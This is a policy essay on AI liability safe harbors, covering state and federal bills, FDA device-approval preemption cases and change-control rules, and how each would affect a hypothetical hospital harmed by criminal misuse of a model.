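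The presumption was later dropped. By January 2026 the Senate's floor analysis listed no liability protection among the bill's provisions, although its cost estimate still assumed the presumption existed. The final version, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed, takes effect on January 1. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary, and the statute expressly does not require developers to hire a verifier.

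One sentence about lawsuits remains in the bill. According to the bill text at CalMatters, an audit performed to the new state standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case over harm from an AI system. Most American courts would have treated the audit that way anyway. The sentence may still help developers a little by making it hard for a judge to keep the audit from the jury, as a judge might in Pennsylvania. It could also help the hospital, which would surely try to show the jury an audit that had flagged the missing safeguard.

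Removing the shield changed who supported the idea. OpenAI backed the final bill even without the shield, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the bill because it would give California its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still being developed.

### Ohio's strong presumption

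Ohio's version keeps the protection that California dropped. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, which Representative Mathews introduced in the 2025–2026 session, the attorney general would license private verifiers, and developers could choose to use one. Each license would name the risks the verifier may check. If a verified model injured someone, the court would presume against liability, but only if the verification was in force at the time and covered the kind of risk that caused the injury.

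The presumption is against liability altogether, not just against a finding of carelessness, so it reaches product liability claims too. To overcome it the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". The plaintiff must also prove that the defendant did at least one of the things on a list, and that this helped cause the injury. The list includes:

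- intentional, willful or reckless misconduct;
- misleading the verifier to get the approval;
- breaking a promise made to the verifier, or a condition of the approval;
- failing to report newly discovered risks, known weaknesses in safeguards or important changes to the model;
- failing to make a correction the verifier ordered.

Ordinary carelessness is not on the list. If the developer told its verifier that it had left out the $3 million safeguard, and the verifier approved the model, the hospital loses. The hospital would win if the filter failed for three hours, the developer kept quiet about it, and the criminal got in during that time, but it would need the logs to prove that a broken promise led to the attack. It would also win if the developer knew of a trick for beating the filter, didn't tell the verifier, and the criminal used that trick.

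Of the American AI bills, this one comes closest to giving developers protection in return for getting approval. An outside verifier approves the safeguards, and the developer then has to keep its commitments and can lose the protection if it hides bad news. The weakness is that the hospital bears the loss when the verifier makes a mistake. The attorney general would normally have to revoke a verifier's license if a model it approved caused a material harm of the kind the verifier was supposed to prevent. That might make the verifier careful, but it would not compensate the hospital.

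The bill lapses at the end of December unless the legislature passes it first.

### Illinois and protection for published documents

An Illinois bill of February 2026 offered much stronger protection and required no outside approval. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), usually called SB 3444, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. The developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report on the model at release. A critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage.

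The conditions were easy to meet. The protocol could be a high-level summary with redactions. It had to state "whether and how" the developer would use outside testers, so a developer that used none could say so. It only had to describe actions the developer *may* take when a model crosses a danger threshold. The duty to follow the protocol ended at release, but most of the example release's plan (the stages, the filter, the incident reports) begins only then.

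A developer could skip even these steps for a model it did not expect to differ materially from an earlier one. It could also qualify by accepting the EU's rules for general-purpose AI or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. Under a literal reading, either commitment would count as compliance with the whole subsection, including the part about recklessness. The drafters very likely did not intend this.

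The size threshold oddly gives developers more protection when an attack does more damage. A developer would face ordinary negligence law for an attack that did $900 million in property damage, but would owe nothing for one that did $1 billion unless the developer had been at least reckless. A damages cap also limits what victims of a catastrophe can recover, but this threshold is more extreme because victims of the largest disasters would recover nothing from a developer that was only negligent.

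SB 3444 might not have blocked the hospital's claim. Apart from harms involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the bill covered only harms in which the model acted "with no meaningful human intervention" and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A criminal who directs the model step by step is intervening. The developer would have to argue that the criminal typed one instruction and the model did the rest, which is becoming easier to argue as models work alone for longer.

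The bill also didn't specify whether the victim has to prove that the developer was reckless or the developer has to prove that it wasn't. In the second case, the hospital would at least get to see the developer's records. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, read the bill as giving victims a very hard task, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). She added that a company's state of mind usually doesn't matter under the law when the company does something highly dangerous.

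Senator Cynthia Lummis's federal RISE Act (*S. 2081*, 2025) would also require publication instead of approval, but its immunity is narrower. It would cover errors an AI product makes while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. The developer would have to publish a model card describing how it tested the product and what the product is for, and a model specification describing how the product is meant to behave. It would also have to warn professionals about known weaknesses. Developers could still be sued for recklessness or willful misconduct.

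Lummis's RISE Act would not affect the hospital's suit, because a criminal is not a professional serving a client. It would matter if one of the hospital's radiologists used the model to read a scan and the model missed a tumor. The patient could then sue the radiologist but not the developer. A developer that discovers a serious new flaw would have 30 days to update its documents, and would lose immunity only for harms after that deadline that the missing update caused. A patient hurt on day 20 by a flaw the developer had known about since day 1 would have no claim against the developer, unless keeping silent that long was reckless. The bill was written to take effect on December 1, 2025, but Congress has not passed it.

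### Ball's certificate for misuse

The best-developed proposal for trading oversight for liability protection comes from Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorize several private bodies to oversee developers that volunteer. A developer that met a body's "heightened standard of care" would be protected from tort claims over users' misuse of its models, but not from claims under civil rights and consumer protection law, unless legislators extended both the oversight and the protection to those areas.

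The hospital's suit is the kind Ball had in mind, since a user deliberately used the model against a third party. If the model had broken into the hospital without a user asking it to, the hospital's claim would apparently survive. SB 3444 did nearly the reverse for hacking, shielding the developer when the model acted alone but probably not when a criminal directed it.

Ball's choice is easier to defend. The criminal is the more obvious wrongdoer in a misuse case, and a developer has less control over its customers than over its own model's behavior. But the developer controls whether there is a filter. The criminal also usually has no money, so protecting the developer in misuse cases tends to leave the victim with nobody to collect from.

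Ball would also certify companies rather than individual models. Developers change their models almost weekly, so certifying each version could be hopeless, which is a serious objection to deployment plans that cover one release. But the hospital could learn very little from a company-wide certificate about whether anyone examined the hacking risk of the model that hurt it.

| Proposal | Who approves | Must the developer keep to its commitments? | The hospital's claim over the criminal's attack |
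|---|---|---|---|
| EU sandbox rule | A regulator, which agrees the plan | Yes | Unaffected |
| SB 813 as introduced | A private certifier | Only as far as the certifier enforces them | Blocked, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| SB 813 as enacted | Nobody has to | Not as a condition of protection | Unaffected, with any audit as evidence |
| Ohio HB 628 | A licensed private verifier | Yes | Blocked, unless it can prove misconduct on the list |
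| Illinois SB 3444 | Nobody | Only until release | Probably unaffected |
| RISE Act | Nobody | It must keep its documents current | Unaffected |
| Ball's framework | An authorized private body | Yes, to that body's standard | Restricted or blocked |

In the American proposals that involve approval, the government approves private verifiers, which approve developers. A hospital that wanted to know why somebody had accepted a 0.2% yearly risk would have to ask the verifier, and the bills allow verifiers to redact their reports.

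### Whether to offer protection at all

Fathom argued that private verifiers could update their standards as AI changes, which a statute can't do. It cited successful precedents, including the board that writes American accounting standards and the LEED program that certifies green buildings. Both became influential, but neither gives its followers immunity. A company can follow accounting standards and still face a fraud suit. These precedents are much better evidence for independent standards than for liability protection.

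TechNet, an industry group that opposed SB 813, made a better argument for protection. In January 2026, after the bill had lost its liability shield, the group complained that it lacked "clear incentives". Developers may not volunteer if they get nothing for it. The Judiciary Committee staff had anticipated this and suggested that the trust of customers, including government buyers, might be reward enough. That is plausible for a company that sells software to hospitals, but less so for catastrophic misuse, where the people at risk are mostly not customers.

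In July 2026, Illinois weakened the premise that lawmakers must choose between voluntary testing and no testing. It required annual audits of major frontier developers without protecting them from lawsuits in return. The law's "safe harbor" only lets a developer comply through an equivalent federal standard, which must include audits at least as strict as the state's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But the Illinois auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework. A body able to withhold valuable protection could demand more, such as the $3 million safeguard, and that remains the best reason to consider a bargain.

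OpenAI, the largest corporate supporter of the Illinois liability shield, no longer wants it. The company testified for SB 3444 in the spring, and PPC Land reported that its spokesperson said it supported "approaches like this" because they reduced serious risks while keeping the technology available. In May it told the Illinois Senate, "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes the May testimony, in which OpenAI said it had been silent on the shield and some people had mistaken this for endorsement. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill, whose main provision was the shield and whose sponsor had called it OpenAI's initiative. Still, the company went on to endorse a rival bill with mandatory audits.

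Anthropic had opposed SB 3444 from April. Munis reported that its head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, because the bill's protection didn't cover recklessness or smaller harms. Anthropic's objection fits SB 3444, which required little more than documents, better than it fits Ohio's bill, under which a developer can lose its protection by hiding a risk. The public may not care about this difference. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that favored the rival bill, told Wired that 90% of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, though they might have answered differently if asked about exemption in return for strict outside approval.

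The Judiciary Committee staff raised an objection that also applies to Ohio. If only intentional wrongdoing defeats the shield, a company that buys a certified model is better off not looking for its dangers, because harm from a danger it doesn't know about can't be intentional. Ohio's duty to report new risks to the verifier only partly answers this objection, because a company can't report risks it has avoided finding. Other industries provide some evidence on whether protected companies take less care.

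Some critics would go further and make developers liable without proof of carelessness. Weil has worked with legislators on bills in New York and Rhode Island that would increase developers' liability. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, also favors strict liability for the most dangerous systems. Under strict liability, the hospital would have to prove only that the model caused its $200 million loss. The approved plan would be no defense, though it might persuade a jury not to award punitive damages.

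PPC Land points out that American law already treats oil spills and nuclear accidents this way. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the nuclear industry's insurance pools paid roughly $71 million for claims and litigation costs. This gave victims a source of money without exposing the companies to unlimited liability. Scientists know fairly well how to prevent nuclear accidents, and regulators enforce those measures. Weil argued against a government backstop for AI without similar regulation, because it would mean giving up on preventing the worst risks.

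Strict liability has problems too. The developer would still argue that the criminal could have used a rival's model, so causation would still be disputed. A $10 billion judgment would bankrupt all but the largest developers, and the hospital would have to share whatever was left with the other victims. Developers would also pay for all the harm their models cause but receive only part of the benefit, which could discourage some releases worth making. Mandatory insurance would help with the bankruptcy problem but not with the other two.

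The two camps may be closer than they look. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that strict liability should apply to systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once, with safe harbors for weaker or narrower ones. A safe harbor from strict liability could return a developer to the negligence rule that applies now. The hospital would keep the rights it has today, and the developer would still have a reason to seek approval. Nearly all the American bills instead start from negligence and reduce the developer's liability from there, so any protection they give the developer reduces what the hospital can already claim.

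## FDA device approval and when it blocks lawsuits

American law already protects some medical device manufacturers from lawsuits in exchange for getting their products approved in advance. FDA reviews some devices closely and others briefly before they go on sale, and the depth of the review largely determines whether an injured patient can sue the manufacturer.

### Two routes to market

Congress gave FDA power over new devices in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. By early that year, women had filed more than 500 lawsuits over an intrauterine contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield, which had caused serious infections and several deaths. The law sorts devices into three classes by risk, with elastic bandages in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II and replacement heart valves in Class III.

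The riskiest new devices are supposed to go through premarket approval, or PMA. The manufacturer files an application with every known study of the device, a full description of its parts and manufacture, and the proposed label. FDA may ask a panel of outside experts for advice. It weighs the device's probable benefits against its probable risks and approves the device only if it finds a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. After approval, the manufacturer must build the device as approved and get FDA's permission for any change that would affect safety or effectiveness.

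Most devices that need FDA's permission take a shorter route called 510(k), after a section of the statute. The manufacturer notifies FDA at least 90 days before selling the device and tries to show that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market (the predicate). The two devices must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also supply data showing that the new device is safe and effective and raises no different safety questions. The 1976 law let existing devices stay on sale, so a chain of predicates can lead back to a device whose safety FDA never reviewed.

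| | Premarket approval | 510(k) clearance |
|---|---|---|
| What FDA decides | Whether the device is reasonably safe and effective | Whether it is equivalent to a device already on sale |
| Submissions in fiscal 2025 | 90 | 4,151 |
| Average review effort in fiscal 2025 | 2,077 hours | 104 hours |
| Average time to a decision | 302 days (fiscal 2023 submissions) | 139 days (fiscal 2024 submissions) |
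| State lawsuits by patients | Mostly blocked | Mostly allowed |

The figures for submissions, hours and days come from FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, which covers the year to September 2025. The 90 submissions include some for major changes to devices FDA had already approved. FDA also has a De Novo route for novel, lower-risk devices that have no predicate, and those reviews averaged 717 hours.

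### Why a quick review leaves lawsuits alone

The 1976 law also has a preemption clause, section 360k of title 21 of the U.S. Code, *State and local requirements respecting devices*. It bars states from imposing a requirement on a device that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones and that relates to safety or effectiveness. The clause does not mention lawsuits, so courts had to decide whether FDA's review had imposed any requirement on the device, and whether a jury's verdict against the manufacturer counted as a state requirement.

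In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed the Lohrs to sue Medtronic over a pacemaker lead that FDA had cleared through its 510(k) process. Lora Lohr's pacemaker had failed in 1990, probably because of a defect in the lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart, and she needed emergency surgery. Medtronic had notified FDA of the lead in October 1982, and FDA had cleared it by the end of November. The Court said the 510(k) process is "focused on equivalence, not safety", so FDA had never required the lead to take any particular form. FDA's letter to Medtronic had warned that the clearance was not an official approval and that suggesting otherwise would break the law. The Court also cited 1987 hearing testimony that a premarket approval (PMA) review took an average of 1,200 hours, compared with 20 for a 510(k) review.

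A 510(k) review now takes about five times as long as it did then, so manufacturers could argue that it has become a real safety review. But preemption is still narrower for cleared devices than for approved ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FD&C Act)* (2026).

### Why a full review blocks them

Charles Riegel was treated with a balloon catheter that had gone through premarket approval (PMA). His doctor used it in an artery where the label advised against it and inflated it beyond its rated pressure, and it burst. The Riegels sued Medtronic over the catheter's design, label and manufacture. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled against them 8–1. Justice Scalia wrote that premarket approval "is federal safety review". FDA examines the particular device and then requires the manufacturer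 to make it with almost no deviations from the application. A jury that found the catheter should have been designed differently would be adding a state requirement to the federal ones.

Scalia also argued that juries are poorly placed to second-guess FDA. The agency weighs the people a device will harm against those it will save. It once approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of those using it survived, because the alternatives were poor. A jury sees the injured patient, but the patients who benefited "are not represented in court".

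Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result, found no evidence that Congress had thought this way in 1976. Justice Ginsburg, the lone dissenter, pointed out that the statute gives injured patients no federal compensation in place of the state claims. She also quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who wrote in 1997 that even the most thorough review can miss a danger and that lawsuits add a separate layer of protection. FDA had changed its position by the time of *Riegel*, where it supported Medtronic.

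Scalia's argument about juries is weaker for the example release. Patients with a heart catheter accept its risks, at least in principle, to get its benefits, and FDA weighs those risks and benefits for the same group of people. The benefits of a model that hacks well go mostly to its users. The hospital may benefit a little if security firms use the model to find flaws in its software, but it never chose to accept the risk.

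If Congress copied section 360k into an AI statute and a regulator gave the example release a PMA-style review, the hospital could not sue over the missing $3 million safeguard, because requiring it would add to what the regulator had approved. If the regulator had only found the model equivalent to last year's model, the suit could go ahead.

### How much depends on the statute's wording

A thorough review does not block lawsuits by itself. FDA reviews new drugs as closely as Class III devices, but Congress never wrote a preemption clause for prescription drugs, so patients can still sue the makers of brand-name drugs for inadequate warnings. The Congressional Research Service traces the rule to *Wyeth v. Levine*, a 2009 Supreme Court decision. A manufacturer can strengthen the warning on a brand-name drug without waiting for FDA approval, so it is liable for a weak one unless there is clear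 evidence that FDA would have rejected the stronger version. The Court later explained that this defense requires the company to have fully informed FDA of the reasons for the stronger warning, and FDA to have refused it. Generic drug makers are protected from most of these suits because they have to copy the brand's label.

The drug rule could be a useful compromise for deployment plans. The hospital could sue over the $3 million safeguard unless the developer had told the regulator about it and the regulator had turned it down.

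In June 2026 the Supreme Court extended *Riegel* to pesticides in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. John Durnell had won more than $1 million from Monsanto after a jury found that its weedkiller Roundup should have carried a cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that the active ingredient was unlikely to cause cancer, and it had approved a label without that warning. The Court held 7–2 that federal law blocked Durnell's claim, because the pesticide statute has a clause much like section 360k. It noted that Monsanto was relying on EPA's specific decision about cancer warnings, not just on the product's registration. The law firm Dechert expects courts to apply the same reasoning to other products with similar clauses, including over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics.

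A federal AI law that displaced state "requirements" could therefore end ordinary negligence suits even if nobody in Congress had discussed them. The June House draft is less likely to have that effect because its wording is narrower. Drafters who want to keep lawsuits can say so in the bill, as Congress did in 2022 when it added new federal rules for cosmetics and expressly preserved state damages claims.

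### Suing over a departure from the approval

*Riegel* still allows patients to sue under state law over a PMA device if the manufacturer violated FDA's requirements, because the state duties then "parallel" the federal ones rather than add to them. For example, Riegel could have sued if Medtronic had made his catheter with thinner walls than its application specified.

But the patient has to know about the departure from the specifications, which are in a confidential application. Federal courts dismiss complaints that don't give enough facts to make a claim plausible, usually before the plaintiff can demand the company's documents. Three appeals court decisions within about four months show how much the outcome depends on the judges.

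*Bryant v. Medtronic* concerned fracture-prone wires for implanted defibrillators. Medtronic had withdrawn the wires from the market in 2007. The patients argued that they could not identify which specification Medtronic had violated without seeing its FDA application. In October 2010 the Eighth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their suits because they had not identified a federal requirement specific to the device that Medtronic had violated. The same month, Medtronic agreed to pay $268 million to settle claims over the wires, so the threat of litigation still helped patients get compensation.

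That December, in *Bausch v. Stryker*, the Seventh Circuit ruled the other way. Margaret Bausch needed a second operation after her artificial hip failed. Six days before her first operation, FDA had told the manufacturer that a component of the hip was adulterated, meaning that its production did not meet federal standards. Stryker later recalled a device with the same catalogue number as hers, according to Midpage's *Bausch v. Stryker Corp*. The Seventh Circuit reversed a lower court's dismissal of her case, reasoning that she could not give more detail without the confidential application. The court also noted, according to Rapoport Law (2023), that if she had examined the failed implant on her own, Stryker could have accused her of destroying evidence.

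A month later the Fifth Circuit dismissed a suit over the same model of hip in *Funk v. Stryker*, because the complaint did not explain how the manufacturing process had departed from the one FDA approved or how the departure had caused the injury. Bexis (2011), who writes a blog for lawyers defending drug and device companies, called the *Bausch* decision "spectacularly bad" and complained that it had created a split between the appeals courts. The Supreme Court declined to review the *Bausch* decision in *Stryker Corp. v. Bausch* (2011).

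Defendants reasonably worry that if a bare allegation of some departure from FDA requirements is enough, any plaintiff can force a company to hand over its files, and the protection loses much of its value. But Bausch had an FDA warning and a recall to support her claim, and most injured people have less evidence than that.

The hospital in the example release would face the same difficulty. If the criminal got in while the misuse filter was down, the Eighth Circuit's approach would require the hospital to describe the failure before seeing any logs. If the plan were also confidential, the hospital might not know that the plan limited such failures to one hour. An AI statute could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring developers to publish the plan's conditions and by giving injured parties the relevant logs before a court rules on a motion to dismiss.

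### Lying to the regulator

In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court considered patients' claims that a consulting company had misled FDA to get bone screws cleared. FDA had refused to clear the screws for use in the spine. The manufacturer and the consultant then applied again, presenting them as screws for the long bones of the arms and legs. FDA cleared them for that use, but surgeons used them in spines.

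The Court held that patients could not sue over the alleged fraud on FDA. It reasoned that policing fraud against a federal agency is a federal job, and that FDA can investigate and punish such fraud itself. FDA may also have reasons not to, for example if a device is helping other patients. Companies that feared fraud suits in 50 states might send the agency large amounts of unnecessary paperwork to protect themselves. The screws had only gone through 510(k), so the patients could still argue that they were defective.

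*Buckman* and *Riegel* together leave what the lower courts call a "narrow gap" for people injured by PMA devices. A patient has to show that the manufacturer broke a federal requirement, but the claim also needs an independent basis in ordinary state law, such as the duty to make a product carefully.

Michigan's drug immunity law conflicted with *Buckman*. According to Secrest Wardle's *Michigan Drug Immunity Repeal Gives Shot in the Arm to Plaintiffs' Bar* (2023), the 1995 law protected a drug's manufacturer and sellers if FDA had approved the drug and not withdrawn its approval, the drug and its label complied with that approval, and the company had not obtained the approval by fraud. The fraud exception was meant to deny immunity to dishonest companies.

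In 2004 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, held in *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst* that patients could not use the fraud exception unless FDA itself had found fraud, but it left the immunity in place. Two years later the Second Circuit, in New York, let Michigan patients who had taken the diabetes drug Rezulin use the same exception, because they were bringing ordinary product claims and fraud mattered only as a response to the immunity defense. The Supreme Court reviewed that ruling but split 4–4, which left both decisions standing. For the next 15 years, a Michigan patient's rights could depend on which federal court heard the case.

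Michigan repealed the immunity in December 2023 because, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate* (2024), the law had relied too heavily on FDA approval and had kept residents and the state's attorneys general out of many national cases over harmful drugs. The Michigan Governor's Office's *Governor Whitmer Signs Bipartisan Bill to Hold Drug Companies Accountable* (2023) describes Michigan as the last state to drop such a shield. The repeal took effect in February 2024, but JD Supra's *Michigan Repeals Pharma Immunity* notes that a rebuttable presumption against liability remains, along with caps on damages for harms such as pain and suffering.

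Several AI proposals rely on a fraud exception like Michigan's. Ohio's bill would take protection away from a developer that misleads its verifier. *Buckman* probably wouldn't interfere with that, because the verifier is a private body with a state license. But if a state protects models approved by a federal agency, with an exception for fraud on that agency, a court could strike out the exception and keep the protection, as the Sixth Circuit did with Michigan's law. Congress could prevent this by writing the exception into federal law, as it did in the SAFETY Act.

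### What changed after *Riegel*

Researchers can treat *Riegel* almost as an experiment because it reduced the liability of PMA manufacturers on a known date without changing FDA's review. Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, compared how approvals changed in high-risk and low-risk product categories. Approvals rose more in the high-risk categories after the decision, as would be expected if fear of lawsuits had been holding manufacturers back. Physicians also changed how they treated patients with devices. Gentry and McMichael think this change is consistent with liability shifting from manufacturers to physicians, whom patients can still sue.

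Approvals may have increased because manufacturers brought out valuable devices that the threat of lawsuits had discouraged, or because they became more willing to sell dangerous ones. Telling these explanations apart would require data on injuries and recalls, not just on approvals and treatment patterns. Several appeals courts had already blocked claims over PMA devices before 2008, so the measured change could understate the full effect of the protection. Other events around 2008, including the financial crisis, may also have affected risky and safe products differently.

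Earlier evidence suggests that liability can discourage useful products. When a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for the implants. Suppliers then became reluctant to sell to implant makers. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared implants with other technologies before and after this surge in risk and found a large drop in implant innovation. They found no significant effect on the suppliers' own patenting in polymers. Congress responded in 1998 with a safe harbor that generally protects suppliers if their material met the specifications in the contract.

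The DuPont case is closer to AI than *Riegel* is in one respect. Like DuPont, a frontier developer supplies a general-purpose input to thousands of businesses, and it might withdraw from a risky use, such as medicine, if the possible damages far exceeded its earnings there. But the researchers measured how a sudden rise in liability affected companies that made very little money from implants. Frontier developers sell their models as their main product, so they have much more to lose by withdrawing.

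### Which reviews of AI models go deep enough

*Riegel* and *Lohr* suggest that a review should displace lawsuits only if the regulator examines the particular model, judges its safety directly, and can refuse approval. The developer should then have to release the model as approved. The existing and proposed reviews compare with FDA's routes as follows.

| Review | Who judges the model's risk | Can they stop the release? | Closest device equivalent |
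|---|---|---|---|
| California's and New York's frontier laws | The developer | No | A filing |
| Illinois audits | Auditors check only that the developer follows its own framework | No | A factory inspection |
| SB 3444's exemption for similar models | The developer | No | A 510(k) with no FDA |
| White House testing order | Federal agencies, for hacking ability | No | Part of the evidence for a PMA |
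| OpenAI's federal proposal | CAISI | No | A PMA review with no decision |
| Ohio's HB 628 | A private verifier, for the risks named in its license | No, but it can withhold protection | A privately run PMA for some risks |
| Anthropic's federal proposal | The government | Yes | A PMA, if approval binds the developer |

No AI review under current American law resembles a PMA. The federal order comes closest, but its tests cover only one dangerous ability and no safeguards. Even Anthropic's proposal would only have the government block models that fail a test, while FDA has to be satisfied that a device is safe before anyone can sell it.

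An equivalence route would be a poor basis for protection, though some developers may prefer it because each new model tends to build on the previous one. A small change in design or training can produce a large change in ability, and the previous model may never have had a full review. FDA has authorized more than 1,300 devices that use AI, according to Emergo by UL's *US FDA Issues 2025 Annual Report*. Most of them very likely went through 510(k), since FDA cleared 3,238 devices that way in 2025 and approved only 41 new PMAs. The makers of those cleared devices remain open to most lawsuits.

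A PMA-sized review of each frontier model would need few people. FDA's 2,077 hours are about one employee's working year, or a dozen people working full time for 30 days. If five developers each released four major models a year, the reviews would take about 20 full-time staff. At FDA's average pay, that would cost roughly $4.4 million a year, a small part of the $100 million or so that Khan reads the House draft as providing for CAISI. AI specialists would cost more than FDA's reviewers, and computing would add to the cost, but the total would probably still be affordable.

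A PMA takes about ten months, including the time the manufacturer spends answering questions, and a frontier model could be out of date by then. Developers also update their models frequently. FDA authorized 2,210 supplements to approved devices in 2025, more than 50 for every new PMA, and it now lets manufacturers get some future changes approved in advance through predetermined change control plans. Reviewers of AI deployment plans would also have to work with weaker evidence than a PMA's clinical results.

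A legislature could limit the protection to the risks that the regulator could examine. For the example release, the law might protect the developer against a claim that it should have tested the model's hacking ability more thoroughly, because the NSA and CAISI can judge such tests. The hospital could still sue over the misuse filter, the size of the first stage and the missing $3 million safeguard until the regulator had a standard for judging them.

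## Changing an approved plan

A regulator approves one version of a model with one set of safeguards, but frontier developers change their models almost weekly, retrain the filters around them, and connect them to new tools. Users also sometimes discover that an unchanged model can do something nobody had tested. Medical regulators face a milder version of this problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same.

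Legislators writing a safe harbor must decide which changes to an approved plan end the protection. Developers will hesitate to improve their safeguards if nearly every change ends it, but if hardly any do, a developer could win approval for a cautious release and then turn it into a different one.

### Amending a drug trial

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a sponsor that wants to change the protocol of a running trial must submit the change to FDA and get the ethics board's approval, in either order. The sponsor does not have to wait for FDA to approve the change, although the agency can still halt the trial.

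The rule covers changes that make a trial safer as well as those that make it riskier. In UCSF's guide for researchers, *Protocol Amendments*, the changes that need an amendment include raising the dose, dropping a safety test, and adding a test that would catch a side effect sooner. An extra test can carry its own risk, as a biopsy does.

A sponsor can skip the wait only when a change removes "an apparent immediate hazard to subjects", and it tells FDA and the board afterward. The University of Wisconsin–Madison IRB's *Changes to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to subjects* gives researchers five business days to report such a change in a device study and 14 in any other. They must also explain why the change could not wait.

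FDA's inspection manual, which HHS quotes, distinguishes a deviation from an amendment. A deviation is usually an unplanned departure from the protocol that is not meant to be permanent. Missing one blood test is a deviation, but a doctor who stops doing blood tests has changed the protocol without approval. The same distinction would apply between a developer whose misuse filter crashes and one that switches it off to save money.

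### Changing an approved device

The maker of a PMA device has several ways to change it, and the wait depends on the kind of change.

| Route | What it covers | When the change can start |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PMA supplement | Changes that affect safety or effectiveness | When FDA approves it |
| 30-day notice | Manufacturing methods | 30 days after FDA receives the notice, unless the agency objects |
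| Special supplement | Labeling, quality control and manufacturing changes that improve safety | When FDA acknowledges the filing |
| Predetermined change control plan | Changes that FDA approved in advance | When the change passes the plan's tests |

The FDA created the 30-day notice in 1998. If the agency finds the supporting information inadequate, it converts the notice into a supplement that needs approval and has a 135-day review, according to MedDeviceGuide's *PMA supplement types explained*.

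The special supplement is a limited model for urgent safety fixes because FDA does not allow it for changes to a device's design or software. A manufacturer can use it to add a warning quickly but not to repair faulty code. An AI law with the same limit would exclude almost every change a developer might need to make in a hurry. The rule on quality control tests is worth copying, though. A manufacturer may use the supplement to add a test but not to replace one that FDA has already approved.

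### Approving changes in advance

Congress created a faster route in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with a predetermined change control plan FDA has already approved. The device must also be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot get a poor device approved by promising to improve it.

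FDA finalized guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts. A hypothetical example in the 2024 text shows how the parts work together. A hospital uses AI software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable, and the manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms.

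1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each change it plans and the reason for it. Here it would retrain the model on more data to cut false alarms. FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
2. **Modification protocol.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and tell users. It sets the pass mark beforehand: significantly fewer false alarms, while the share of real emergencies the software catches stays within a fixed margin of the original's. The data for the final test must be separate from the training data.
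3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the tests control the risks.

If the retrained model passes, the manufacturer can release it without asking FDA again. If it fails because of the change itself, the manufacturer must record the failure and not implement the change. The manufacturer can repeat the test only if something other than the change caused the failure.

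In FDA's example, the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer needs a new submission to market the software for that purpose, because the plan included no method for testing predictions. Tying the requirement to marketing suits medical devices, since doctors generally rely on the uses a manufacturer claims. But criminals can exploit abilities that an AI developer doesn't advertise, so an AI rule should apply when the developer learns of a dangerous new ability.

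A manufacturer also usually needs a new submission if it makes a listed change but tests it differently from the protocol. FDA treats failure to follow the plan as a deviation, which generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the agency can seize the device or seek a court order. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission too.

Manufacturers have begun to use these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, an AI tool that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The updated version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, on patients whose data had not been used to train it.

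Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, counted 794 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a predetermined change control plan. Dabek and colleagues could not identify what was holding manufacturers back. They also found that 28% of the plans had no public description of at least one recommended element, such as how the manufacturer would notify users.

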